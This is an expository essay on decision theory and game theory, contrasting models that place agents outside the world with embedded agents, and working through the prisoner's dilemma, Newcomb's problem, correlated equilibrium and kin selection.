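# Formal models of multi-agent interaction that place the agents outside the world

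## What it means to model agents from outside the world

Formal models of multi-agent interaction are mathematical descriptions of several decision-makers whose choices jointly determine what happens to each of them. Economists use them to study markets and auctions, and computer scientists use them to design robots, trading programs and other systems that must interact with similar systems. Most of these models come from two traditions. Game theorists, following the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, ask what each player should do when the outcome depends on everyone's choices. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning study agents that learn by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward while other agents are learning too.

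Most models in both traditions place the agents outside the world. The world has its own rules, and the agents send actions into it and receive observations from it, but the reasoning that leads from an observation to the next action happens outside it. A model with this structure is *dualistic*, or *decoupled*; some writers say *Cartesian*, after Descartes' division of mind from body. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is any program on a physical computer. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the computer scientist Orseau pointed out that the world both contains and computes such a program.

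### Alexei and Emmy

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant gave the best-known illustration of the difference in a post, *Embedded Agents* (2018), which introduced two characters called Alexei and Emmy. They reused the characters in a longer survey, *Embedded Agency* (2019).

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head. The only thing he might be unsure of is which game he is playing, so he keeps every candidate in mind and rules out the ones that the pixels contradict. Because his brain is not in the game, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging.

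Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy is part of the world she is trying to predict, so the action she is about to choose is one more fact about it. She is smaller than that world and cannot store even one complete and correct model of it, so she cannot learn by listing candidate models and crossing off the wrong ones. She can also modify herself, for better or worse. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, whereas Alexei acts on the universe from outside and observes what happens.

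The reference site Arbital gives two everyday examples in its entry *Cartesian agent*. A person who eats the wrong mushroom starts to think differently. A person who drops an anvil on their own head smashes the thing that was receiving observations, rather than receiving an observation of an anvil followed by a low reward.

Demski and Garrabrant draw four features of embedded agents from Emmy's situation. Such agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and have parts similar to those of the environment. Demski and Garrabrant warn against reading the list as a partition, because the features overlap. For example, an agent can improve itself only because it has parts to rearrange.

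### Actions, observations and histories

Alexei's side of the contrast has an exact form. In the notation of Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, time runs in steps $t = 1, 2, \ldots$ At each step the agent picks an *action* $a_t$ from a finite set. The environment answers with an *observation* $o_t$ and a *reward* $r_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things are going for the agent. The pair $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$ is a *percept*. A *history* is the record of everything the agent has done and seen so far:

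$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}.$$

Two rules drive the process. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h_{<t})$ of each action after each history. An *environment* $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$ of each percept after each history and action. Start with the empty history, draw an action from the policy, draw a percept from the environment, append both to the record, and go round again. The probability of any particular history is then a product:

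$$\nu^{\pi}(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t e_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\; \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}, a_k).$$

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the right pays 1 with probability 0.3; otherwise they pay nothing. The agent's policy is to choose the first lever by a fair coin, then stay with a lever that has just paid and switch away from one that has not. The history "left, paid, left, paid" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.32. The 0.5 and the 1 come from the policy, and the two 0.8s come from the machine.

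This division of factors expresses the separation between agent and world mathematically. Any policy can be paired with any environment that has the same actions and percepts, and replacing one doesn't change the other's factors. The set-up is otherwise very permissive. Both rules may depend on the entire history, so an environment in which an action has an effect a thousand steps later fits as easily as the lever machine does.

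### Several agents in one world

With $n$ agents, each agent $i$ has its own policy $\pi_i$. At each step, a single shared world receives all the agents' actions and returns a percept to each agent.

```
  policy 1        policy 2                policy n
   |    ^          |    ^                  |    ^
 action |        action |                action |
   |  observation  |  observation   ...    |  observation
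   |  + reward     |  + reward             |  + reward
   v    |          v    |                  v    |
 +--------------------------------------------------+
 |                 one shared world                 |
 +--------------------------------------------------+
```

Agent $i$ sees only its own actions and percepts, though a percept may carry news of what the others did. The agents move simultaneously, and the probability of a joint action is the product of the separate probabilities:

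$$\Pr(a_t^1, \ldots, a_t^n \mid h_{<t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_t^i \mid h_{<t}^i).$$

The behavior of two agents can still become correlated over time, because both may react to the same events. But within a single step, given the past, the draw for one agent carries no information about the draw for another.

In game-theoretic terms, an agent is a player, a policy is a strategy, and a reward is a payoff. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole interaction as one long game, which can be cooperative, competitive or mixed.

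If we fix every policy except agent $i$'s and average over whatever agent $i$ cannot see, we get an ordinary single-agent environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call this the agent's *personal environment* in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The other agents are now part of the environment, so all the single-agent mathematics applies again.

This is lopsided because each agent is part of every other agent's personal environment but not its own. If agent 1 tries to predict agent 2 while agent 2 tries to predict agent 1, then agent 1 is in effect part of its own environment, but it has beliefs only about environments that exclude it. In a related criticism, Demski and Garrabrant point out that a lone dualistic agent can be larger than its world, as Alexei is larger than his game, but agents cannot all be larger than a world that contains other agents of the same size.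 Game theorists deal with this by dividing the world into agents and non-agents and treating the agents specially, which Demski and Garrabrant consider almost as bad as plain dualism.

### Best response, Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

A *best response* is a policy that earns an agent the most, given what it believes about the other agents and the world. If those beliefs are correct, a best response does as well as possible in the agent's personal environment. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response when the others are held fixed. Learning theorists often use a looser version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A policy is an $\varepsilon$-best response if no alternative would earn at least $\varepsilon$ more, and an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium consists of such policies.

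Some games have an equilibrium only if the players choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat any predictable choice, so in equilibrium both players pick each move with probability one third, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

The prisoner's dilemma needs no chance. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice, and receive these payoffs (the first number goes to player 1):

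| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore the best response to either move, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would do better if they both cooperated and got 2 each. Both comparisons hold the other player's move fixed while varying one's own, which is contentious when the two players are copies of one program.

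### Why modellers keep the agent outside

Separating the agent from the world is a simplifying assumption that turns "choose the best action" into a well-defined maximisation. If $R(a)$ is the reward that follows from action $a$, the best action is $\arg\max_a R(a)$, the input at which the function is highest. Finding it requires a value of $R$ for every available action, including those the agent will never take.

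From outside the world, we can calculate these values by putting each policy into the product formula in turn and keeping the machine's factors fixed. On the lever machine, "always left" earns an average of 0.8 per press and "always right" earns 0.3. Leike and colleagues note that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy if there are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards are bounded, and the weights on future rewards have a finite sum.

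From inside, the same question can fall apart. Demski and Garrabrant ask about an agent that may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If the agent is part of its own model of the world, and understands itself well, it may already know that it will take the ten. What, then, is the five worth? The usual recipe takes the expected payoff conditional on the action,

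$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] = \sum_u u \,\frac{P(u, a)}{P(a)},$$

and for an action with $P(a) = 0$ this divides by zero. Leaving the agent a sliver of uncertainty about its own behaviour makes the fraction defined without making it sensible. In one of their examples a robot almost always goes left, and can imagine itself going right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. It correctly expects damaged circuits to have bad consequences, and so it keeps going left, having learned nothing about what lies to the right.

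Demski and Garrabrant concede that such puzzles look easy to an onlooker, who can try different agents in the problem and compare the results. But the onlooker must first have described the world with a place where different agents can be inserted, and producing that description is most of the work.

The separation also makes it possible to rank agents against each other. In a dualistic model, the environment responds to an agent's actions but has no access to its code. Orseau and Ring (2012) observe in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that if the environment contains the agent's code, then for every agent there is an environment that gives that agent a reward of 0 forever and gives all others 1. No agent can then do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. This is a loss for anyone who wants a general theory of good behaviour, so I don't think dualistic modelling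 is mere carelessness. Orseau and Ring still see a practical danger in it, because an agent that fails to recognise that outside forces might alter its computer or memory may take very large risks.

### Embodied and embedded

A simulated robot dog's legs have mass, the floor pushes back on them, and a boulder can pin them down. The dog's policy, the neural network that chooses its joint movements, runs in a separate process outside the simulated physics. If the boulder lands on the dog's head, the network keeps receiving sensor readings and sending commands as before. The dog is *embodied* because it has a body in the simulated world, but its policy is not *embedded* there.

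Reinforcement learning textbooks draw the line in the same place for physical machines. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *The definition of self*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment, and would do the same with an animal's muscles and skeleton. The agent is whatever makes the choices. Having a body therefore does not by itself make an agent embedded, and a chatbot without a body is still embedded because it runs on hardware that can overheat.

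Writers do not always use "embodiment" and "embedded" in the same way. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, use "embodiment" for the condition that sensors, policy and actuators are all part of the environment's state, which this report calls embeddedness. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls an agent "embedded" when its controller runs in the real world instead of a simulation, whatever the model behind it assumes. Christov-Moore and colleagues also point out that their condition can be met to different degrees. A simulated creature might need to find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp, or might lose a limb and with it some of its actions, while nothing in the environment can affect the algorithm that selects its policy.

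### Five assumptions

"Outside the world" combines several claims that a physical system can violate separately. Five of them matter for multi-agent models, and each corresponds to something in Demski and Garrabrant's list, though not one to one.

The model lists the actions and observations in advance, and nothing else passes between agent and world. Two programs on one computer can break this assumption without exchanging a message, because when one uses the processor heavily, the other slows down and can time the delay. This corresponds to the first feature of embedded agents, their lack of well-defined inputs and outputs. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) presents a milder case, with experiments and a proof about learning agents whose surroundings hold traces of the past. These agents still interact with the world only through the listed actions and observations,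 but they need fewer observations to represent their history because the environment serves as an external memory.

These models also assume independent choice, meaning that one agent's policy can vary while all others stay fixed. The assumption fails for two robots that run the same deterministic program on the same sensor readings, because they will always swerve to the same side. Demski and Garrabrant don't list this assumption separately, but it relates to their first two features, which concern channels and size. They note that a world sufficiently larger than an agent has room for copies of it, and an agent with copies no longer has well-defined input and output channels. Exact copying is only the extreme case. Meulemans and colleagues name two ways for agents to end up alike, which are a common origin (shared genes, or one base model behind several AI systems) and separate arrival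 at the same solution to the same task.

Models that place agents outside the world assume that reasoning takes no time, energy or space in the world and leaves no trace there. But a drone that spends two seconds computing how to avoid a tree is two seconds closer to the tree, with less charge in its battery. Embedded agents are also smaller than their environment. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this limit and proves that the capacity of an automaton embedded in its environment cannot exceed the size of its internal state space, which is finite. Without the assumption that reasoning uses no resources, some idealized agents no longer make sense as machines. For example, AIXI, the best-known theoretical model of a universal learning agent, would compute forever and never act.

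*Protected policy.* Nothing that happens in the world can rewrite or delete an agent's policy. This assumption fails if, for example, a power surge corrupts the chip that stores a robot's control program. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares the protected agent to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons in response to the screen but whom the game cannot overwrite. A protected agent can still learn, because its policy is a rule for all histories and can prescribe different behaviour after each one. The assumption excludes interference with the rule itself. It relates to the third feature, self-reasoning and self-improvement, because if an agent can reach and edit its own code, other things may be able to reach it too. It also relates to the fourth, because a policy made of ordinary matter can be damaged like any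 other physical object.

These models assume a *fixed set of players*, whose number and identity are given and do not change. But a program can copy itself onto a second machine, turning one player into two in the middle of the game. This possibility comes mostly from the fourth feature, that agents and environment consist of similar parts, so new agents can form from existing material. New agents can also form inside an existing one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and starts a subroutine devoted only to making money. If the subroutine is capable enough, there are now two agents with conflicting goals.

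Theorists have dropped some of these assumptions and kept others. Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality*, as Orseau and Ring describe it, drops the assumption of unlimited computation. The policy runs on a given computer architecture for a short time at each step, perhaps a hundredth of a second, and if it hasn't produced an action by then, a default action is used. The agent is still separate from its environment. In Orseau and Ring's own *space-embedded* model, the agent proposes its next policy at each step, but the environment decides the actual one, so nothing protects the policy from the environment. An external device with unlimited computing power still runs the agent's code and returns the results instantly.

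Their *space-time-embedded* agent lacks that device as well. The environment itself computes the agent, which can be pictured as the contents of one tape in a many-tape machine, with no special interface around it. Only the agent's starting program is clearly separate from the rest. After the first interaction the boundary may blur or vanish, and it is then unclear where the agent ends and what it would mean for the agent to die. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

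## Strategic games and the assumption that players choose independently

Unlike Orseau and Ring's model of an agent on a tape, a strategic game has no time, no machinery and no world beyond a table of payoffs. A strategic game, also called a game in *normal form*, consists of a list of players $1, \ldots, n$, a set $S_i$ of strategies for each player $i$, and a payoff function $u_i$ for each player, which assigns a number to every complete list of choices $(s_1, \ldots, s_n)$. The prisoner's dilemma has two players with two strategies each, so a table with four cells can show both payoff functions.

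A game in *extensive form* adds a tree that shows who moves when, what each player knows when they move, and where chance intervenes. A strategy is then a plan for every situation in which the player might have to move, which makes it the same kind of object as a policy. On a tree, one player's move can respond to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in early 1950. John Nash told Flood and Dresher that the players' failure to defect throughout did not show that defecting in a single round would be irrational. Over many rounds a player can punish an earlier defection, so the moves come to depend on each other. The plans remain independent, because either player could adopt a different plan while the other's stayed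 the same.

### Where independence enters

The payoff function already contains a form of independence, because it has a value for every combination of strategies. The payoff table includes a cell for "I cooperate and you defect" even if something about the two players guarantees this never happens.

Independence is assumed again when players randomise. A *mixed strategy* $\sigma_i$ gives a probability to each of player $i$'s strategies, and these probabilities multiply across players by the same product formula as simultaneous actions do. The formula is right for players who each have a private coin and no way to communicate. The economist Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives an example where players do worse under this restriction. In his version of the dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone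 defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator 0. If they use a shared coin to decide which of them defects while the other cooperates, each gets 3 on average. With separate coins, they can't both average 3. If both cooperate with probability $p$, each expects $2p^2 + 6p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 4p - 3p^2$, which has a maximum of about 2.33 at $p = 2/3$.

The definition of Nash equilibrium relies on independence in another way. It requires, for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i'$,

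$$u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(s_i', \sigma_{-i}),$$

where $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's strategies and $u_i$ for the average payoff. The same $\sigma_{-i}$ appears on both sides. Player $i$ deviates and nobody else moves. This is a claim about what would happen if a player chose differently, whereas the product formula is a claim about how often combinations occur, and a theorist can give up the product formula without giving up this.

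### A partner who may be a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player gets 2 if the partner cooperates, plus 1 if the player defects. If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, then cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $2p + 1$. Defecting is therefore better by exactly 1 whatever the player believes about the partner, as long as $p$ is the same in both expressions.

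Now suppose that the player is a program. With probability $a$ its partner is another copy of the same program, running on the same inputs, and will do whatever it does. Otherwise the partner is an unrelated program that cooperates with probability $q$. Suppose also that the player's choice gives no clue about which kind of partner it has. The probability that the partner cooperates then depends on what the player does:

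$$\Pr(\text{partner cooperates} \mid \text{I cooperate}) = a + (1-a)q,$$

$$\Pr(\text{partner cooperates} \mid \text{I defect}) = (1-a)q.$$

Put these into the payoffs and subtract:

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{cooperate}] - \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{defect}] = 2\big(a + (1-a)q\big) - \big(1 + 2(1-a)q\big) = 2a - 1.$$

The stranger's probability of cooperating, $q$, cancels out of the comparison, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever $a$ exceeds 1/2. For example, with $a = 0.8$ and $q = 0.3$, the expected payoff is 1.72 for cooperating and 1.12 for defecting.

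Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should calculate this way. The calculation above follows *evidential decision theory*, under which the best act is the one the agent would be most pleased to learn it had performed, so the agent weighs outcomes by their probability conditional on the act. Under *causal decision theory*, the agent considers what each act would cause. Its act cannot affect the partner in the other room, so it uses the same value of $p$ for both acts and defects, even when $a = 1$. Meulemans and colleagues say that causal decision theory treats the agent's choice as an independent intervention on the world, and they count the theory among the foundations of classical game theory.

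In ordinary life the two theories rarely disagree, because when an act is good news, the reason is usually its effects. They disagree when an act is only a sign of something good or bad and does not cause it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined a Calvinist who believes that God settled long ago who would be saved, and who abstains from sin in order to have been saved. Abstaining may well be evidence that the Calvinist was saved, but it does not cause the salvation. Causal decision theorists think that someone who cooperates with a copy of themselves makes the same mistake.

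### The dispute over exact copies

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that philosophers had already been having this dispute over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. In that problem, a person receives an opaque box and may also take a thousand dollars from a transparent one. The opaque box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected them to leave the thousand, and nothing otherwise.

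Lewis removed the inessential parts of Newcomb's problem. The prediction need not come before the choice, and nobody needs to make one. The problem requires only that the million depend on some process that could predict the choice, and that the chooser be unable to influence whether the million is paid. The obvious process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the chooser in a replica of the situation and seeing what it does. The replica could be a pattern of bits in a computer or another person in the same position, such as a fellow prisoner. Lewis's two prisoners are each offered a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each prisoner also faces Newcomb's problem.

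The theories can disagree even when the replica is a poor one. Lewis takes the agent's confidence that the two choices will match, averages it over the two acts, and shows that the theories disagree once this average exceeds $(1+k)/2$, where $k$ is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For prizes of a thousand and a million, the threshold is 0.5005. In the dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the prizes are 1 and 2, so $k = 1/2$ and the threshold is 0.75. A partner who is a copy with probability $a$ and a stranger otherwise has an average reliability of $(1+a)/2$, which exceeds 0.75 exactly when $a$ exceeds 1/2, so Lewis's formula gives the same result as the derivation above.

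Lewis would defect no matter how alike the two prisoners were. Whether the other prisoner takes the thousand doesn't depend on his choice, so he is a thousand dollars better off taking his own. The forum post *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version with the same sums, in which an agent and her twin know that they reason alike, and points out that two causal reasoners leave with only $1,000 each. Lewis could accept this result, because either one would have left with nothing if they alone had declined the thousand.

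Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation in *Scientific American* in 1983. He reasoned that two equally good reasoners who face the same dilemma should reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. The only possible outcomes are then 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so a reasoner who sees this cooperates. Hofstadter called such people *superrational*. He also tested the idea on twenty friends, who each made one choice that counted against all nineteen others. Each pairing paid $3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, and $5 to the defector and nothing to the cooperator when the choices differed. The friends were clever and all considered the same letter on their own, but they did not decide alike as copies would. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all twenty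 had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

The argument is harder to dismiss for real copies. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe whose two halves match exactly, with a double of himself in the other half. If he wants a bird in that half killed, he only has to throw a stone at the matching bird in his own. He called this "quasi-causing" and considered it just as good as causing for guaranteeing that things get done.

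The economist Ken Binmore has long opposed such arguments. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he recalls his mother asking what would happen if everybody behaved like that, and his silent answer that he was not everybody. In a review of a book by Robert Axelrod, he attributes a "Symmetry Fallacy" to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, who had argued in the 1960s for one-shot cooperation. His most relevant reply, in *Playing Fair* (1994), is that if two players cannot help choosing alike, they can reach only two of the table's four cells. That leaves a choice between 2 and 1, which one person could make alone. Cooperating is then correct, but the game is no longer the prisoner's dilemma. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) similarly traces the two recommendations in Newcomb's problem to two different Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another.

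Binmore is right that a normal-form game, by definition, assigns payoffs to all four cells, and that the argument for defection is valid inside such a game. He is also right that symmetry alone proves little. Schmidt-Petri observes that the symmetric structure of the dilemma already leads two payoff-maximising players to behave alike. If both defect because defection dominates, their choices match, but the match gives neither player a reason to cooperate.

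But the definition doesn't settle which game two copies of a program are playing. If the copies are deterministic and get the same inputs, they always act alike, so the cells where their actions differ describe runs that never occur, and a modeller who draws the usual table has described the situation wrongly. Hofstadter and Leslie are right that neither copy then ever receives the extra 1 for defecting against a cooperator, but they don't show that one copy influences the other. Lewis's case for defection relies on what he would have received if he alone had chosen differently. For an exact deterministic copy, that means imagining a program that fails to do what its code dictates. This is uncomfortably close to the robot that can imagine itself turning right only after a cosmic ray has hit its circuits.

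Much of the disagreement goes away if we ask about the programmer instead. Someone who writes the code for both copies causes both moves, so even a causal decision theorist would write a program that cooperates. What remains in dispute is how the program should reason once it is running and can no longer choose its code. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the answer may depend on where one draws the boundary around "yourself", since a boundary that includes both copies puts both moves under one agent's control. (Programs that can read each other's source code don't need this argument, because each can make its move depend on what it reads.)

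### Types, signals and states of the world

Economists had other reasons to let players' behaviour be correlated, and they found ways to do it without making the players copies of each other. Their three best-known extensions of the strategic game change what the players know and how their choices are linked. They still assume that reasoning takes no resources and that players' policies are protected from interference.

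*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) analyses games in which players don't know each other's payoffs. Two competing firms, for example, may not know each other's costs. Firm 1's price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, on what it believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this infinite regress by giving every player a *type*, which summarises that player's payoffs and information. The game opens with a lottery over combinations of types. Every player knows the odds but sees only their own type. A strategy is then a rule that assigns an action to each type the player might have been, and the ordinary tools of game theory apply again.

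Harsanyi's model keeps independent choice even when types are correlated. Suppose that both firms have high costs with probability 0.4, both have low costs with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. A firm that learns its own costs are high then assigns probability 0.8 to its rival's costs being high too, and can expect their prices to match. This correlation comes entirely from the lottery that assigns the types. Once the types are settled, each firm chooses separately, and a firm considering a different price treats its rival's rule as fixed.

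Harsanyi also keeps the channels fixed. If one army doesn't know whether its enemy has a certain weapon, he lists the weapon among the enemy's options anyway, but gives an enemy without it a payoff so low for "using" it that it would never choose to. This turns uncertainty about what others can do into uncertainty about their payoffs. The method works for any action that some player can conceive of, but for no others. Harsanyi also considers an equivalent game in which every possible type is a separate player, so that two firms with three possible cost levels each become six players. This larger number of players is still fixed before play begins.

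In 1974 Aumann let the players act on correlated signals. A device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution $p$ and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if nobody gains by disobeying while the others obey. For every player $i$, every suggested action $s_i$ and every alternative $s_i'$,

$$\sum_{s_{-i}} p(s_i, s_{-i})\,\big(u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i', s_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

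The game of chicken shows what this adds. Two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Aumann gives both drivers 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The three Nash equilibria give the drivers (2, 7), (7, 2) and about 4.67 each. Suppose instead that a device picks "both swerve", "only driver 1 swerves" or "only driver 2 swerves" with probability 1/3 each, and tells each driver only their own move. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying gives 4 on average and disobeying gives 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. No Nash equilibrium, in which the drivers choose independently, gives both of them that much.

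The signal is a new channel, but it is part of the model from the start. The device links the drivers' actions, so the product formula no longer holds. Independence is only partly lost, however, because each inequality still compares two actions for one player while holding $s_{-i}$ fixed. The device is therefore useless in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who is told to cooperate always gains 1 by ignoring it.

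Aumann's 1987 model needs no device. It starts from a set $\Omega$ of *states of the world*, each of which describes everything any player might be uncertain about, including what every player does. A player's information groups the states that this player cannot tell apart. All players share one *prior*, a probability distribution over states before any information arrives, and each knows their own act. A player is rational at a state if no other act would have a higher expected payoff given the player's information there. Aumann proved that if everyone is rational at every state, the resulting distribution of acts is a correlated equilibrium, and that every correlated equilibrium can arise this way. Players don't have to randomize, because the probabilities represent their uncertainty about one another.

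Aumann's model includes the players' acts in the states of the world, so it resembles a model of embedded agents and can represent a pair of copies. However, its test of rationality still assumes that players choose independently. For example, the model could have two states, "both cooperate" and "both defect", each with probability 1/2. In the first, a player knows its own act and so knows that its partner cooperates. The test compares the 2 it receives with the 3 it would receive by defecting *against that cooperating partner*, so the player fails. But the 3 comes from a combination of acts that occurs in neither state. The link between the copies is part of the model's probabilities, but the test doesn't use it to work out what the player would have received by defecting.

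Aumann anticipated part of this worry. He asks how a player's own choice could help it to guess what others will do, and answers that the player "is not really conditioning on his choice" but on the information that led to it. This is convincing for drivers at a traffic light, who see the signal before they act. Two copies of a program may have no such earlier information, because the reasoning itself links their acts. He also says that the model describes the viewpoint of an outside observer, who doesn't know what the players will want to do. So the model includes the players' acts in the world but leaves out the deliberation behind them. The theory also assumes that every player can work with a state space that describes everyone's knowledge of everyone else's knowledge, which no agent smaller than its world could store in full.

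Economists have argued more about the shared prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial and notes that Aumann's result depends on it. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that correlated equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of rationality. Aumann acknowledged the assumption's importance, and constructed a zero-sum game without a shared prior in which both players rationally expect to win 3.

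### Can a player assign probabilities to its own choice?

Some philosophers object to assigning probabilities to a player's own acts. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is deciding between. The agent picks the act it likes best, however probable that act was, so the probabilities don't affect the choice. Bets can't reveal them either. If I offer you ten dollars on the condition that you cooperate, I can infer from your answer how much you mind cooperating, but not how likely you thought you were to do it. Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. He held that someone who is already certain which option they will take has no other options left to evaluate.

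Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, drew a related restriction from logic. He proposed that a theory of choice needs a principle of *acyclicity* to block paradoxical reasoning in which a choosing agent refers to itself, just as theories of truth must deal with sentences that refer to their own falsehood. He applied the principle to the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem. Harsanyi had been careful on this point thirty years earlier, having his players assign probabilities to everything they don't know, or "at least" to the variables that don't depend on the players' own strategy choices.

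The objection has little effect on evidential decision theory in the copies calculation, even though that theory conditions on the agent's own act. The derivation used $a$ and $q$, but not the probability that the program cooperates. A programmer can know that if this program cooperates then its copy does too, without predicting what the program will do. The objection causes trouble only if we insist on defining a conditional probability as a ratio with the probability of the act in the denominator.

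Spohn and Levi's objection to assigning probabilities to one's own choices is a bigger problem for causal decision theory, which needs a single probability $p$ that the partner cooperates. If the program gives probability $x$ to its own cooperation, then $p = ax + (1-a)q$, so $p$ depends on the kind of probability they reject. This makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection gains 1 at any $p$, but it matters in chicken. Suppose a driver in Aumann's version faces an exact copy and gives probability $x$ to its own swerving. By causal reasoning, swerving is then worth $4x + 2$ and going straight is worth $7x$. If the driver is sure it will swerve, going straight looks better by 7 to 6, but if it is sure it will go straight, swerving looks better by 2 to 0. The reasoning undermines every firm decision it produces and settles only at $x = 2/3$, where the two options are worth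 the same. An evidential reasoner compares 6, the payoff if both swerve, with 0, the payoff if both go straight, and swerves.

As I read them, Spohn and Levi object only to my using a probability for my own act to decide what to do. Other players and observers still need probabilities for my act, and Aumann's theorem requires nothing more. Spohn later proposed *dependency equilibria*, which allow probabilistic links between players' choices. Meulemans and colleagues drew on these for the embedded equilibria of agents that count themselves as part of the world.

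### Populations in which like meets like

Evolutionary game theorists can study correlated strategies without settling any of this, because their players don't deliberate. An organism inherits its strategy and plays it against whomever it meets, and organisms that earn more leave more offspring. In the simplest models organisms meet at random, which makes each organism's strategy independent of its opponent's. Under this form of the independence assumption, defectors in the prisoner's dilemma always earn 1 more than cooperators, and cooperation dies out.

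Relatives often live near each other, though, and relatives tend to share strategies. Suppose that a fraction $x$ of the population cooperates. With probability $r$ an organism meets another of its own kind, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. Average payoffs are then

$$W_C = 2\big(r + (1-r)x\big), \qquad W_D = 1 + 2(1-r)x,$$

and $W_C - W_D = 2r - 1$. Cooperation spreads if and only if $r$ exceeds 1/2. If one organism in ten cooperates and $r = 0.6$, cooperators earn 1.28 and defectors 1.08. With offspring in proportion to payoff, the next generation contains about 11.6 per cent cooperators, and the share keeps growing.

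This is a case of the biologist William Hamilton's 1964 rule that a gene for helping relatives spreads when $rb > c$, where $b$ is the benefit to the relative helped, $c$ is the cost to the helper and $r$ is their relatedness. Here $b$ is 2 and $c$ is 1, the amount a cooperator forgoes. Full siblings, with a relatedness of 1/2, are exactly at the threshold, and members of a clone are well above it. In 1979 Alan Grafen also assumed that players meet their own kind more often than chance would predict, when he analysed contests between relatives in the hawk-dove game, a biological version of chicken.

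The algebra is the same as for the program facing a possible copy, with $r$ in place of $a$ and $x$ in place of $q$. Brian Skyrms drew attention to this parallel in the 1990s. A biologist calculates a strategy's fitness by averaging its payoffs, weighted by the probability of meeting each kind of partner *given* that strategy, which is how an evidential decision theorist evaluates an act. With enough correlation, natural selection can therefore establish a strategy that does strictly worse than an alternative against every possible partner.

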